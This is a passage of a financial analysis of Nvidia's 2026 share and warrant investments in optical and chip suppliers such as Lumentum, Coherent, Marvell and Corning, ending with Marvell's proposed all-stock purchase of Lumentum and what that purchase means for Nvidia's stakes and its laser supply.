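If Nvidia mainly wanted lasers, it could have ordered them or paid in advance. With an order, the supplier still has to find the money for a factory. A prepayment provides the money, but the supplier then owes goods. Suppose a laser maker spends a $1 billion prepayment on a factory and its other customers then cancel their orders. It still owes $1 billion worth of lasers and will receive no more cash for them. If it had sold $1 billion of shares instead, it would owe nothing, and the new shareholder would bear part of the loss. A supplier whose factories have sat idle before has good reason to prefer selling shares.

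Buying shares is riskier for Nvidia than prepaying a supplier, but it lets Nvidia gain some of the value that its orders create. Nvidia had a first-day paper gain of about $330 million on its Coherent shares, which a prepayment would not have produced, but that gain was gone by the end of the month.

Asia Times sees a further advantage, which it calls "queue stratification". It argues that a laser maker that can't fill every order will favour a customer that owns 4% or 5% of it, even if no contract requires this. That is plausible but hard to test. Lumentum's managers also answer to the owners of the other 96%, who would lose money if the company neglected better-paying customers. Nvidia has capacity rights anyway, and according to notes of Hurlston's talk, its options on further output are the reason for Lumentum to hurry. Both are contract terms that Nvidia could have negotiated without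 buying shares.

NAND Research also says the investments give Nvidia influence over the suppliers' research plans. A large customer usually has some of this influence already, since suppliers design new products to meet its needs. The shares probably add little to it, especially at Lumentum, where Nvidia's preferred stock doesn't let it vote for directors.

Other suppliers have expanded for Nvidia without selling it a stake. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues in *Jensen Huang on Anthropic, OpenAI, China, and demand for inference tokens* that Nvidia's hold on its supply chain depends more on information than on contracts. He says companies such as TSMC and Micron build factories because Huang shows them how much demand he expects and they trust Nvidia to sell what it buys. Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract. Nvidia's list of American-traded shareholdings at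 the end of March included neither TSMC nor Micron.

Coherent and Marvell are both far larger than Lumentum and can more easily pay for their own factories. Equity is most useful when a supplier is small compared with the expansion its customer wants, so the case for buying shares is strongest for Lumentum, weaker for Coherent and weakest for Marvell.

Even Lumentum might have expanded without Nvidia's money. By the day of the deal, it had already identified a factory and was negotiating for it, according to Quartr's *Lumentum (LITE) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026). Nvidia's investment supported the plan, but Lumentum could perhaps have borrowed the money or built more slowly. According to Quartr's *Coherent (COHR) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026), Coherent expected its agreement with Nvidia to encourage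 other customers to sign long-term contracts. The reported offers to Lumentum in May suggest that this was happening across the industry, though the shortage alone could explain them.

### A return on spare cash

Nvidia had more cash than it needed to run its business. Tom's Hardware describes it as reinvesting in the AI industry instead of hoarding the money or using it all to buy back shares. Charles Schwab's *Stocks That Own Stocks* adds that Nvidia returned $41.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends in fiscal 2026 and still had authority to buy back another $58.5 billion. The $6 billion it invested in Marvell, Lumentum and Coherent was about 15% of what it returned that year, so it could make the investments and still return cash to shareholders.

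Investments of this size can't add much to Nvidia's profits. Charles Schwab gives the example of CoreWeave, whose shares rose from about $87 to $108 by mid-May. Nvidia's paper gain of roughly $480 million on its January purchase was less than 1% of the $68 billion in revenue it reported for one quarter.

Schwab also distinguishes Nvidia from investors such as Berkshire Hathaway, which choose companies by their valuation and expected growth. The terms of Nvidia's investments support that distinction, because an investor interested mainly in profit would probably have pushed for better ones. Nvidia bought Lumentum shares after Lumentum's market value had risen steeply, and it paid more for Marvell shares than the previous day's closing price. The companies did not announce that Nvidia received any warrants.

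Financial return was therefore probably a secondary motive. Nvidia can sell the shares later, though, so if they hold their value, it will have supported its suppliers at little cost.

### Forecasts for the shares

An analyst's price target is an estimate of where a share will trade, usually in a year's time. Just after the Marvell deal, the investment bank Stifel repeated its recommendation to buy Marvell, with a target of $120, according to AllMind's *Marvell stock gets Stifel buy rating reiteration on Nvidia partnership*. Stifel evidently liked the partnership but didn't raise its target, which was 21% above the share price at the time, $99.13, and 37% above the price before the deal, about $87.80.

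Other analysts had similar price targets. Later in the spring, Barchart put the average target of 35 analysts at $119.53, 11.6% above a share price of about $107. At $120, Nvidia's stake would be worth $2.6 billion, a gain of about 31%.

These forecasts depended on much more than NVLink Fusion. Singh and Lamba report that Marvell expected its revenue to approach $15 billion in fiscal 2028. The Next Web reports that revenue from custom accelerators was expected to double from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026 to $3 billion in fiscal 2028, or about a fifth of the total. Most of Marvell's sales would still come from optical parts, switches and other products.

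Morgan Stanley had a $260 price target for Nvidia in March and ranked it as its top choice among chip shares, according to Rallies' *NVIDIA Plans 1,000+ GTC 2026 AI Sessions and Commits $2B to Coherent*. Stakes of $2 billion could hardly affect the target for a company with more than $200 billion in annual revenue. They would matter to Nvidia's share price mainly if they prevented a shortage or kept customers from switching to another connection system.

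Forecasts for Lumentum and Coherent depended on how soon data centres would adopt co-packaged optics. In June, after Huang praised Marvell in a speech in Taiwan, the Baptista analyst Ishan Majumdar predicted that the amount of optical equipment in each AI rack would soon rise sharply. In Morningstar's *Why Lumentum, Coherent and other optical stocks are rocketing toward big gains*, he calls the change "a near-term build, not a someday story". His prediction is easier to check than a price target because it can be compared with shipments of lasers and co-packaged switches, regardless of how the stock market moves.

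## Share prices, production and new investments from April to October 2026

By autumn, Majumdar's forecast that optical equipment would soon spread through AI racks looked premature. Lumentum's sales were rising steeply, but little of that revenue came from lasers for co-packaged optics. Chief executive Michael Hurlston expected these lasers to bring in about $50 million a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum's quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* (2026). That is about 3% of the revenue Lumentum later forecast for that quarter. He expected customers to start using co-packaged optics for scale-up networks in 2028.

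### Sales and orders

All three suppliers reported record revenue.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September | Latest quarter's growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumentum | $808 million | $1,006 million | $1,263 million | 136.5% |
| Coherent | $1,806 million | $2,046 million | About $2,370 million | 50% |
| Marvell (quarters end about a month later) | $2,418 million | $2,739 million | $3,155 million | 52% |

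Most of Lumentum's growth came from products it already sold in volume. In the June quarter it shipped record numbers of EMLs, the lasers used in fast plug-in modules, and complete 800-gigabit-per-second modules. Shipments of its optical circuit switches doubled from the previous quarter. Sales of pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long fibre routes, rose 80% from a year earlier. Lumentum also raised some prices, which helped lift its adjusted gross margin from 37.8% to 50.4% in a year. SmartArena's *Lumentum v prvom fiškálnom štvrťroku viac než zdvojnásobil tržby* (2026) gives Lumentum's revenue forecast for the December quarter as $1.575 billion to $1.625 billion.

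AP (2026) reported that Lumentum lost $7.16 billion in the June quarter on revenue of $1.01 billion. The loss came from a one-off, non-cash charge of $7.8 billion, which Lumentum recorded when it converted some of its bonds into shares, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI光通信需求强劲，Lumentum上季营收翻倍，本季指引更超预期，债务重组致超70亿巨亏*. Presumably the shares had become worth far more than the debt they replaced. The new shares also diluted Nvidia's stake. A loss of $84.65 a share implies an average of about 84.6 million shares over the quarter, which would put the stake at no more than about 3.4%, down from 3.9% in March.

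Coherent's growth was slower, partly because it had sold some businesses. Its revenue rose 34% in the June quarter, or 42% excluding those businesses. Data centres and communications made up 79% of revenue. Industrial revenue fell 16% to $430.5 million, and Futurum's *Coherent Q4 FY 2026 Earnings* (Burke, 2026) described weak industrial demand as a continuing drag. In the September quarter, data centre revenue grew 79%, according to 东方财富网's *AI光互连“卖爆了* (2026).

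Marvell's revenue growth also sped up. It was 28% in the quarter ending 2 May and 51.9% in the quarter ending 31 October, the latter according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026). 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026) reports that data centre revenue rose 75% and that Marvell expected it to more than double in the following quarter.

The partnership with Nvidia can't explain much of this growth, because the custom chips Marvell sold in 2026 came from projects that began well before March. In August, Matt Murphy attributed the growth to connectivity products and said he expected custom chip sales to grow faster in the second half of the fiscal year. He didn't mention NVLink Fusion in that results announcement (Marvell, 2026).

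Orders ran further ahead than revenue. In October Hurlston told Bloomberg that Lumentum had sold out through 2029, according to Holloway (2026), in *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*. A few weeks later Lumentum reported a customer's purchase commitments of more than $5 billion, well above its $3.0 billion revenue for the whole of fiscal 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) describes this as its second major design win in co-packaged or near-packaged optics, but does not name the customer. (Near-packaged optics puts the optical parts next to the processor's package instead of inside it.)

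Coherent began its new fiscal year in July with a record backlog and expected quarterly revenue to pass $3 billion by the end of that year, according to Quartr's *Coherent (COHR) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. By November it was forecasting growth above 60% and its first $4 billion quarter by fiscal 2028 (Ehsan, 2026, *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*). In its August announcement, Marvell called its AI bookings "exceptionally robust" but gave no total.

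### Progress on the factories

Lumentum announced its Greensboro factory with Nvidia's investment, and in August it was still converting the plant from gallium arsenide, another chip material, to indium phosphide. Hurlston expected the plant's first revenue in early 2028 and full production between the end of that year and 2029.

Until Greensboro opens, Lumentum is adding equipment at two indium phosphide plants in Japan. It expected to ship over 50% more EMLs in the December quarter than a year earlier but still fall well short of demand. Hurlston said Lumentum was "very much further behind" on the high-powered lasers needed for co-packaged optics, because demand had grown faster than output even though production was on schedule. Nvidia's investment had not ended the shortage, though its capacity rights may have protected its own share of the lasers.

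New plants also need more raw wafers. In July Lumentum agreed to buy indium phosphide wafers from AXT, a Californian supplier, until the end of 2031. It paid a deposit of $43.5 million to reserve capacity and will owe a second deposit of the same size later. Hurlston thought AXT and a Japanese supplier could provide enough wafers for now, but said that could change within a quarter or two.

Coherent made faster progress. In February, before Nvidia invested, it planned to double its indium phosphide capacity by the end of 2026, according to Barchart. It was moving from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers, which it expected to cut costs by more than half. By August, it expected to double capacity a quarter early, according to Webull's *Coherent (COHR) Stock Holds Steady As AI Optics Margins Strengthen*. Chips from the 6-inch lines also had a lower failure rate than those from the older lines, which is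 unusual for a new process.

Nvidia's investment did little to cause the doubling, because new equipment takes so long to install that Coherent must have ordered much of it before March. The money may have helped Coherent finish early, but it more likely went towards the next expansion.

### Where Nvidia's money went

Nobody can trace Nvidia's dollars to particular machines, because money is interchangeable. A better test is whether each company could have paid for the same things without Nvidia's investment.

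Lumentum probably could have paid for its expansion without Nvidia's money, at least through June. It spent $167 million on plant and equipment in the June quarter, up from $125 million in the previous one, while its adjusted operating profit was $369 million. Its cash and short-term investments still fell by $434 million to $2.74 billion, mainly because of the bond conversions. That was more than the $2 billion Nvidia had invested, so most of the investment was in effect still unspent and available for the Greensboro plant.

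Several other customers were also helping Lumentum expand, without becoming shareholders. They had signed long-term agreements for pump lasers that offset part of its planned spending. Hurlston expected to announce more such agreements within a couple of quarters, possibly including some for Greensboro's output.

Although Coherent was the larger company, it depended more on Nvidia's cash. Coherent (2026) reported spending $1,103 million on property, plant and equipment in the year to 30 June, two and a half times as much as the year before. Its operations generated only $79.5 million, largely because it added $1.1 billion to its inventories. It raised another $526 million by selling businesses and an equity stake, and repaid about $480 million more than it borrowed.

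Coherent covered the gap by selling shares to Nvidia, which raised $1,998.6 million after costs. It ended June with $1,987 million in unrestricted cash and short-term investments. Without the sale, the same spending and debt repayments would have left it with almost nothing, though it could have borrowed more, repaid less debt or sold shares to someone else.

Coherent was also spending quickly. Its cash, including restricted cash, fell from $3.05 billion to $2.59 billion in the June quarter. At that rate, $2 billion, the amount Nvidia invested, would last a little over a year. Ehsan asks whether the spending will pay off before the biggest orders arrive.

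Marvell had the least need for the money. In the six months to 1 August, its operations generated $1.24 billion, more than four times the $282 million it spent on property and equipment. Nvidia's $2 billion was more than enough to cover the February purchases of Celestial AI and XConn, which Marvell had agreed to before Nvidia invested. Marvell also spent $400 million buying back shares over the six months and ended the period with $3.93 billion in cash.

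Marvell increased its research spending to $741 million in the latest of those quarters, from $519 million a year earlier. Some of the increase came with the two acquisitions, and Marvell's own cash flow could have paid for the rest.

### Share prices

The suppliers' share prices did not rise together, although their sales did. The table compares the price Nvidia paid per share with a later share price for each company.

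| | Nvidia's price in March | Later price | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell | $91.84 | $161.45 | About 4 December | +76% |
| Lumentum | $695.31 | $880.41 | About 14 August | +27% |
| Coherent | $256.80 | $161.11 | 5 November | −37% |

This is a poor ranking because the prices are from different dates. InTickers' *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) Stock Analysis* gives a price from the summer, when enthusiasm for optical companies was high. InTickers' *Marvell Technology, Inc. (MRVL) Stock Analysis* gives a price from after Marvell agreed in November to buy Lumentum, so that price also reflects investors' opinion of the deal.

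An August agreement lets Google buy Marvell shares at $206.58, which was probably close to the market price when the two companies set it, as is usual for such agreements. If so, Marvell's shares more than doubled in the four or five months after Nvidia invested, then lost about a fifth of their value by early December.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Coherent Sheds 12% After Q1 2027 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026) reports that Coherent's shares fell from $183.51 to $161.11. That price is surprisingly low, because on 12 August the shares had gained more than 200% in twelve months and almost 16% in one, according to 李, in *光通信巨头Coherent业绩与指引全面超预期，称新财年需求异常强劲，盘后仍跳水*. A share split doesn't explain it. The same 24/7 Wall St. article reports that the fall erased roughly $4 billion of market value, which implies about 180 million shares, near Coherent's actual count of 196 million.

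Part of that day's 12.2% fall reflected a wider market decline, as the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies lost 5.2%. But Coherent had opened the day 29% below the price Nvidia paid, before most of that fall.

Marvell's rise also owed a lot to the wider market for chip shares, as it had on the day of Nvidia's investment. Chip shares rose very strongly in the spring. As a rough guide, Intel's share price nearly quadrupled between the end of December and the end of June, though Intel also had good news of its own and Nvidia as a shareholder. It would be a mistake to credit Nvidia's investment with most of Marvell's gain over the same months.

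Lumentum and Coherent are better compared with each other, because Nvidia invested the same sum in both on the same day, with similar promises of orders. Coherent's shares fell far below the deal price while its revenue was growing by 50%, which suggests that Nvidia's backing was not enough to support a share price for long. Lumentum's shares also had some help from index funds when the company joined the Nasdaq-100 on 18 May.

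By August, investors already expected excellent results from Lumentum and Coherent. Lumentum's shares swung more than 5% in both directions after it reported its results on the evening of 11 August. Coherent's shares rose 8.2% the next day, then fell by as much as 8% in after-hours trading, even though its results beat forecasts for revenue and profit. In October, Lumentum's shares rose nearly 6% on the news that it had sold out through 2029, which let investors judge several years of sales instead of one quarter.

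### Amazon's and Google's claims on Marvell shares

Amazon and Google, like Nvidia, have a claim on Marvell's shares. Both are Marvell customers that hold warrants, and they have to buy Marvell's products to earn most or all of their shares.

Amazon received its warrant on 2 December 2025, when Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI. It covers up to 1,045,171 shares at $87.0029 each. Amazon earns the right to buy the shares as it purchases Photonic Fabric products, directly or indirectly, until the end of 2030. Marvell did not publish how much Amazon must purchase to earn the right to each share. Amazon has until December 2031 to use the warrant, and can pay in cash or by giving up some of the shares. If Amazon earned the right to all the shares, the warrant would be worth about $78 million with Marvell at $161.45, and Amazon could take that as roughly 482,000 shares.

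On 18 August 2026 Marvell issued Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. The warrant came with an agreement of 29 July under which Marvell develops chips to go with Google's TPUs, including accelerators for running trained AI models, network and storage controllers, and chips that compute close to memory.

Google earns 1,360,867 of these shares after a year, regardless of its purchases. The other 57,610,040 vest in 240 equal steps of about 240,000 shares, one for each $500 million of custom-chip revenue that Marvell receives from purchases by or for Google. If Google buys $5 billion of chips and Marvell's shares reach $250, those purchases would let Google buy about 2.4 million shares at $206.58 each, $43.42 below the market price. The gain of about $104 million would be equivalent to a 2% discount on the chips. At a share price of $161.45, Google would gain nothing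 by using the warrant, but it has until August 2033 to do so.

Google would have to generate $120 billion in custom-chip revenue for Marvell by early 2033 to earn every share under the warrant. That is more than $18 billion a year, while in the spring Marvell expected about $15 billion from all its customers in fiscal 2028. Google may therefore never earn all the shares. It would have to make about $43 billion of purchases to earn more shares than Nvidia already holds.

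| | Nvidia | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 March 2026 | 2 December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| Form | Convertible preferred stock | Warrant | Warrant |
| Maximum common shares | 21,778,000 | 1,045,171 | 58,970,907 |
| Price per share | About $91.84 | $87.0029 | $206.58 |
| Cost of all the shares | $2 billion, already paid | $91 million | $12.2 billion |
| Condition | None | Photonic Fabric purchases | Mostly custom-chip purchases |
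| Possible holding | 2.3% | 0.1% | 6.2% |

The last row assumes that Nvidia converts all its preferred shares and that Amazon and Google earn and buy every share for cash. It starts from Marvell's average of 897.4 million shares in the quarter to 1 August, which already includes Nvidia's shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell Technology Q2 2027* (2026) puts Google's warrant at up to 7% of Marvell. This is slightly higher than the table's figure, apparently because it leaves the new shares out of the total.

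These arrangements differ mainly in the timing of the payments. Nvidia paid Marvell $2 billion on the first day and will lose money if the shares fall below $91.84, whether or not the partnership produces any sales. Google announced no payment for its warrant and does not have to use it if the shares do badly. Marvell commits shares to Google only as Google's chip orders arrive, and collects up to $12.2 billion if Google later buys them for cash.

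Warrants like Google's also reward repeat business more directly. If Google is choosing between Marvell and Broadcom for its next chip, spending another $500 million with Marvell brings it more shares, whereas Nvidia's stake doesn't grow when it works more closely with Marvell. Google's warrant is probably more useful to a company trying to win custom-chip orders, even though it brought in no cash at the start.

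Nvidia's investment did little to restrict Marvell. Less than four months after selling shares to Nvidia, Marvell agreed to develop more chips for Google's TPU systems, which compete with Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's investment in Corning

Nvidia also invested in Corning, which makes the glass fibre, cables and connectors that carry light around a data centre, on 6 May. Many headlines put the deal at $3.2 billion, but Nvidia initially paid only $500 million.

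Nvidia received two warrants from Corning, according to MT Newswires' *Nvidia Gets Warrant to Purchase Up to 15 Million Shares of Corning* (2026). One is a pre-funded warrant for up to 3 million shares at $0.0001 each, like the one Nvidia had bought from Nebius. The other lets Nvidia buy up to 15 million shares at $180 each, which would cost another $2.7 billion. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes optical AI infra supply deal with Corning* (2026) explains that the $3.2 billion total combines this amount with the initial $500 million. If the entire $500 million was for the pre-funded shares, Nvidia paid about $167 for each and nothing for the larger warrant.

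This arrangement is much safer for Nvidia than its March investments. If Corning's shares fell to $90, the 3 million pre-funded shares would be worth $270 million, a loss of $230 million, and Nvidia would leave the larger warrant unused. A $2 billion stake bought at $180 would lose $1 billion. If the shares rose to $250, the larger warrant alone would be worth $1.05 billion.

Corning, by contrast, received a quarter of the cash that each March supplier got. It will receive the rest only if its shares do well enough for Nvidia to want them, which is also when Corning could most easily raise money elsewhere. But Corning is a long-established manufacturer and may have cared more about orders than cash.

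The industrial terms of the deal closely resemble those agreed with the laser makers. Corning will build three factories in North Carolina and Texas and create more than 3,000 jobs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this will raise its American capacity for optical hardware tenfold. Fibre capacity will grow by more than 50%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Inks $500 Million Deal for Shares in Fiber Maker Corning* (2026). RCR Wireless describes the agreement as a long-term priority order that will give Nvidia better access to Corning's products.

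The Corning deal had the same purpose as Nvidia's March laser deals, combining a stake in a supplier with more American production of a part Nvidia needed. But Nvidia paid differently and put far less of its own money at risk. It may have made similar deals that do not appear in its quarterly list of shareholdings, which leaves out warrants.

Meta had signed a $6 billion contract with Corning without taking any shares, a deal that RCR Wireless describes as a more straightforward purchase of fibre. Corning was evidently willing to promise supply to a large customer in exchange for orders alone, so Nvidia probably took the warrants mainly to share in any gains from its own orders.

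## Marvell's agreement to buy Lumentum in November 2026

On 2 November 2026 Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum with its own shares. The merger would combine two of the three companies in which Nvidia invested in March. Marvell, which designs chips that compete with Nvidia's GPUs, would also gain control of one of Nvidia's two main laser suppliers. According to Bloomberg data cited in *Marvell to buy Nvidia-backed Lumentum in a $115bn all-stock deal* (Dina, 2026), the deal is the largest of 2026 by equity value, and the largest ever in technology apart from the merger of SpaceX and xAI.

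### The terms

Marvell and Lumentum (2026) set a fixed exchange ratio of 4.5 Marvell shares for each Lumentum share, whatever the shares are worth when the merger closes. The companies valued the offer at about $1,132 per Lumentum share, a premium of about 23.9%. Both figures use closing prices from 28 October, just before news of the talks reached the market.

Marvell's current shareholders will own about 67% of the combined company and Lumentum's about 33%. These percentages are "fully diluted", so they include shares that employees, bondholders and others have the right to receive later. Matt Murphy will remain Marvell's chairman and chief executive. Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, and two other Lumentum directors will join Marvell's board, which now has seven members.

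Both boards approved the merger unanimously, but both companies' shareholders and regulators must still approve it. The companies expect to close it in the first half of 2028.

Marvell will issue more than 400 million new shares for the purchase, nearly half as many as it already has outstanding. Its own cash, $3.93 billion in August, could not have covered much of the price.

Marvell notified the Securities and Exchange Commission on the morning of the announcement. secwatch.observer's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum in $115B all-stock deal at 23.9% premium* (2026) shows that the company used the headings for financial results and general disclosures. American companies have four business days to report the detailed terms of a merger agreement, such as break-up fees, under a separate heading.

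### Why reports gave three different values

News reports valued Lumentum at $76 billion, $102.5 billion or $115 billion. All three figures can be right, because they measure different things.

| Value | What it measures | Value per Lumentum share |
|---|---|---|
| About $76 billion | Lumentum's market value on Friday 30 October | About $839 |
| $102.5 billion | Marvell's offer for Lumentum's shares, at 28 October prices | About $1,132 |
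| $115 billion | Enterprise value, which includes debt | |

At $1,132 a share, the $102.54 billion offer covers about 90.6 million Lumentum shares. Those shares were worth about $914 each on 28 October, or $83 billion in total, so the premium added almost $20 billion. Lumentum's shares then fell about 8% over the next two days, which widened the gap between its market value and the value the companies had put on the offer.

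Enterprise value is the value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. Lumentum had $2.74 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With shares valued at $102.5 billion, it would need more than $15 billion of debt to have an enterprise value of $115 billion, which is implausible for a company with $3.0 billion in annual revenue.

Most of the difference probably comes from shares that Lumentum has not yet issued. Its bondholders can exchange some of their bonds for shares, its employees hold share awards, and Nvidia's preferred shares convert into common ones. The ownership split supports this explanation. If Lumentum had only 90.6 million shares, its shareholders would own about 31% of the combined company. The companies expect them to own 33%, which would require roughly 100 million shares, worth about $113 billion at $1,132 each.

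### Why both companies' shares fell

The value of the offer depends on Marvell's share price. The $1,132 value given for 4.5 Marvell shares implies a price of about $251.56 each on 28 October. Two days later, according to Dina, Bloomberg put Marvell's market value at $172.2 billion, or roughly $197 a share. At that price the offer was worth about $885 per Lumentum share, only about 5% above Lumentum's own price, so most of the advertised premium had disappeared before the companies announced it.

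MarketWatch's *Lumentum's stock pops as investors cheer a possible sale to Marvell* (2026) reports that in the first reaction to the talks, in after-hours trading on 28 October, Lumentum rose 8.6% and Marvell fell 8.4%. Such moves are usual in a takeover. Investors expected Marvell to pay a premium, which would benefit Lumentum's shareholders at the expense of Marvell's. But because Marvell was much larger, it lost about $18 billion in market value, while Lumentum gained only about $7 billion.

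On the morning of 2 November, Lumentum's shares fell about 10% and Marvell's about 5%, and the two companies together lost some $16 billion in market value. Investors may have thought the companies would be worth less together than apart, since a merger that only moved wealth from one group of shareholders to the other would have pushed the two prices in opposite directions. Other news may also have affected the prices, because Lumentum published its quarterly results that morning and Marvell kept the midpoint of its revenue forecast unchanged.

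Marvell's 5% fall automatically reduced the offer by 5%, to about $840 per Lumentum share. Lumentum's shares were then trading at about $755, so anyone who bought them would gain about 11% if the merger closed and Marvell's price held steady. Investors normally demand such a discount for waiting and for the risk that a merger will fail. A wait of up to 20 months, with antitrust reviews, justifies a fairly large discount.

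Professional traders may have added to Marvell's fall. A trader can earn the 11% without betting on Marvell's price by buying one Lumentum share and selling 4.5 borrowed Marvell shares. When the merger closes, the trader receives 4.5 Marvell shares for the Lumentum share and returns them to the lender. This common strategy supports the target's price and depresses the buyer's.

By about 4 December, Marvell's shares were at $161.45, 36% below their price on 28 October. AI shares had also fallen generally, so the merger accounts for only part of the drop. At that price, the offer was worth about $727 per Lumentum share, a fifth below Lumentum's share price before news reports of the talks.

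### Marvell's case for the merger

Marvell makes most of the electronics in an optical link but not the laser. Its Photonic Fabric chiplet, for example, needs a light source from another company. The merger would give Marvell lasers, along with Lumentum's transceivers, optical circuit switches and indium phosphide laser factories.

Marvell and Lumentum argue that the parts of an optical link can no longer be designed separately. In a plug-in module, a laser from one supplier can work with a DSP from another because both follow a common specification. In co-packaged optics, heat, power and signal quality affect all the parts at once. Engineers who design the chip and laser together can, for example, use a weaker laser with a more sensitive detector. The combined company plans to sell complete, pre-tested optical systems so customers can deploy them sooner.

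Marvell and Lumentum expect to serve every distance AI data travels, from links between data centres to links inside a single chip package. They estimate the total market at $550 billion. Such estimates include all the sales a company might compete for, and the two companies' latest quarterly revenues, combined and annualized, equal only about 3% of that amount.

Murphy spoke of "an opportunity that comes along once in a generation". The more specific promise was cost savings of more than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the savings would take almost 20 years to equal the premium, calculated at 28 October prices, and Marvell's existing shareholders would receive only two-thirds of them. The merger also has to produce extra sales for Marvell's shareholders to gain from it.

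The companies also expect the merger to raise Marvell's adjusted earnings per share in the first year after closing. This forecast is weaker than it seems, because adjusted earnings usually exclude the cost of writing down acquired patents and customer contracts, which could be many billions of dollars in a deal of this size.

The exchange ratio looks reasonable. Lumentum brought in 29% of the two companies' combined revenue in the latest quarter, and its shareholders will receive 33% of the combined company's shares. Lumentum's revenue was growing much faster than Marvell's, which could justify the larger share.

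The purchase would, however, expose Marvell to a new kind of risk. Marvell pays other companies to make its chips, so it has never had to keep a laser factory busy. Lumentum's plants have high fixed costs and take a long time to build, and they were partly idle as recently as 2024. If customers cut their orders in 2029, just as new production lines reach full output, Marvell would bear the cost of the unused capacity.

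### What Nvidia would own

Nvidia holds 2,876,415 Lumentum preferred shares, each convertible into one common share. At 4.5 Marvell shares per Lumentum share, Nvidia would receive about 12.94 million Marvell shares. Nvidia also holds Marvell preferred shares that convert into at most 21,778,000 common shares, so its total could reach about 34.7 million.

Nvidia would own about 2.6% of the combined company, or slightly less if Google and Amazon eventually use all their warrants. That is almost the same percentage as its 2.4% stake in Marvell before the merger, but of a larger company.

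The table shows what Nvidia's future holding would be worth at three Marvell share prices. Nvidia paid $4 billion for the two stakes.

| Date | Marvell share price | From the Lumentum stake | From the Marvell stake | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October, used in the announcement | $251.56 | $3.26 billion | $5.48 billion | $8.73 billion | 118% |
| 30 October | About $197 | $2.55 billion | $4.29 billion | $6.84 billion | 71% |
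| About 4 December | $161.45 | $2.09 billion | $3.52 billion | $5.61 billion | 40% |

Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the Marvell stake. At the December price, the Marvell shares that Nvidia would receive for its Lumentum stake were worth only 4.5% more than it had paid for that stake nine months earlier. Its Lumentum shares could well have been worth less on the market than those Marvell shares, since Lumentum had traded below the value of the offer on the day of the announcement.

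The companies' statement describes the exchange only for Lumentum's common shares, but the terms of Nvidia's preferred shares cover mergers. Under those terms, any merger that leaves Lumentum's shareholders with less than half of the votes in the combined company counts as a "deemed liquidation event". This merger seems to qualify, because Lumentum's shareholders will own about a third of the combined company. In such an event, Nvidia receives its proceeds as if it had already converted its preferred shares to common shares, even if an antitrust waiting period would normally have stopped it from converting them.

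Another clause makes each preferred share convertible into whatever a common shareholder receives. Either way, Nvidia should get the value of 4.5 Marvell shares for each of its Lumentum shares. It is unclear whether Nvidia will receive ordinary Marvell shares, which carry a vote for directors, or a preferred version without that vote. Even with ordinary shares, Nvidia could vote for directors with only about 1% of the combined company's shares, because its existing Marvell shares would not carry that vote until converted.

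### How Nvidia can vote on the merger

Nvidia can vote on the merger at both companies because its preferred shares carry votes on everything except the election of directors. The antitrust waiting period limits conversion of the shares but doesn't affect these votes. Marvell's *8-K* (2026) on the June annual meeting confirms that the preferred shares already had voting rights at that meeting.

Nvidia has about 3% of the votes at Lumentum and about 2.4% at Marvell, so it could tip a close vote at either company but could not stop a merger that most other shareholders wanted. Delaware law, which governs Lumentum, generally requires approval from a majority of all voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Marvell's shareholders have to approve the issue of new shares because it is so large.

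Nvidia also has a separate right to block changes that would harm its Lumentum preferred shares, but this probably doesn't let it veto the merger. The clause covers changes to the shares' terms and doesn't mention mergers, and Delaware courts have generally read such clauses narrowly. Nvidia would also have trouble showing harm, since it would receive the same price as everyone else.

The exchange ratio matters little to Nvidia as an investor, because it owns a similar percentage of each company. A higher premium raises the value of its Lumentum stake but lowers the value of its Marvell stake. If the merger created no new value, the agreed ratio would increase the combined value of Nvidia's stakes by only about 1%, or roughly $90 million at 28 October prices. Nvidia has much more at stake as a buyer of lasers.

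### Nvidia's laser supply under Marvell's ownership

The "future capacity access rights" that Nvidia obtained from Lumentum in March should remain in force until the merger closes, because Lumentum will stay independent until then. They will probably survive the closing too, because a buyer that acquires a whole company normally takes on its contracts, including unfavourable ones.

The main exception would be a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end or renegotiate a contract if the other gets a new owner. The companies haven't published the supply agreement, so it could include one. Nvidia was a large customer with $2 billion to invest when it negotiated the agreement, and would have had good reason to seek protection against a sale to a competitor. A clause that let Lumentum's new owner cancel Nvidia's capacity would be much more surprising.

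Even if the rights survive, they will cover only what the agreement specifies, and only while it lasts. Nvidia will have to negotiate later orders with Marvell, whose interests differ from those of an independent laser maker.

Suppose lasers are scarce and Marvell has a batch that cost $40 million to make. It can sell the batch to Nvidia for $100 million, for a gross profit of $60 million. Or it can combine the lasers with its own chips and other parts, which cost another $70 million, and sell complete optical links to a cloud company for $220 million, for a gross profit of $110 million. While lasers are scarce, Marvell does better by keeping them. Once there are enough lasers, it can make both sales and would give up profit by turning Nvidia away.

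The timing of the merger is therefore awkward for Nvidia, which invested in Lumentum to support capacity that Marvell may now own before most of the lasers arrive. Lumentum's Greensboro factory should bring in its first revenue in early 2028, at about the time the merger is due to close, and reach full production later.

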